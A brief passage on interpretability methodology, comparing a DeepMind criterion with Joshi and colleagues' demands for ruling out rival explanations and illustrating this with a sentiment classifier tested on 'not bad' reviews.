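The DeepMind team's criterion already includes a version of what Joshi and colleagues demand, because whether success on a proxy should change your mind depends on how else the success could have come about. Joshi and colleagues' version is more exact, but nobody can list every rival explanation, and the theorems that guarantee identifiability have assumptions that need testing too. A reasonable compromise is to name the most plausible rivals and choose a task on which they make different predictions. For example, a few reviews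 that say "not bad" can probably show whether a classifier responds to "bad" alone or to "bad" without "not". Both explanations predict the same response to reviews without "not", so adding more of those wouldn't help.
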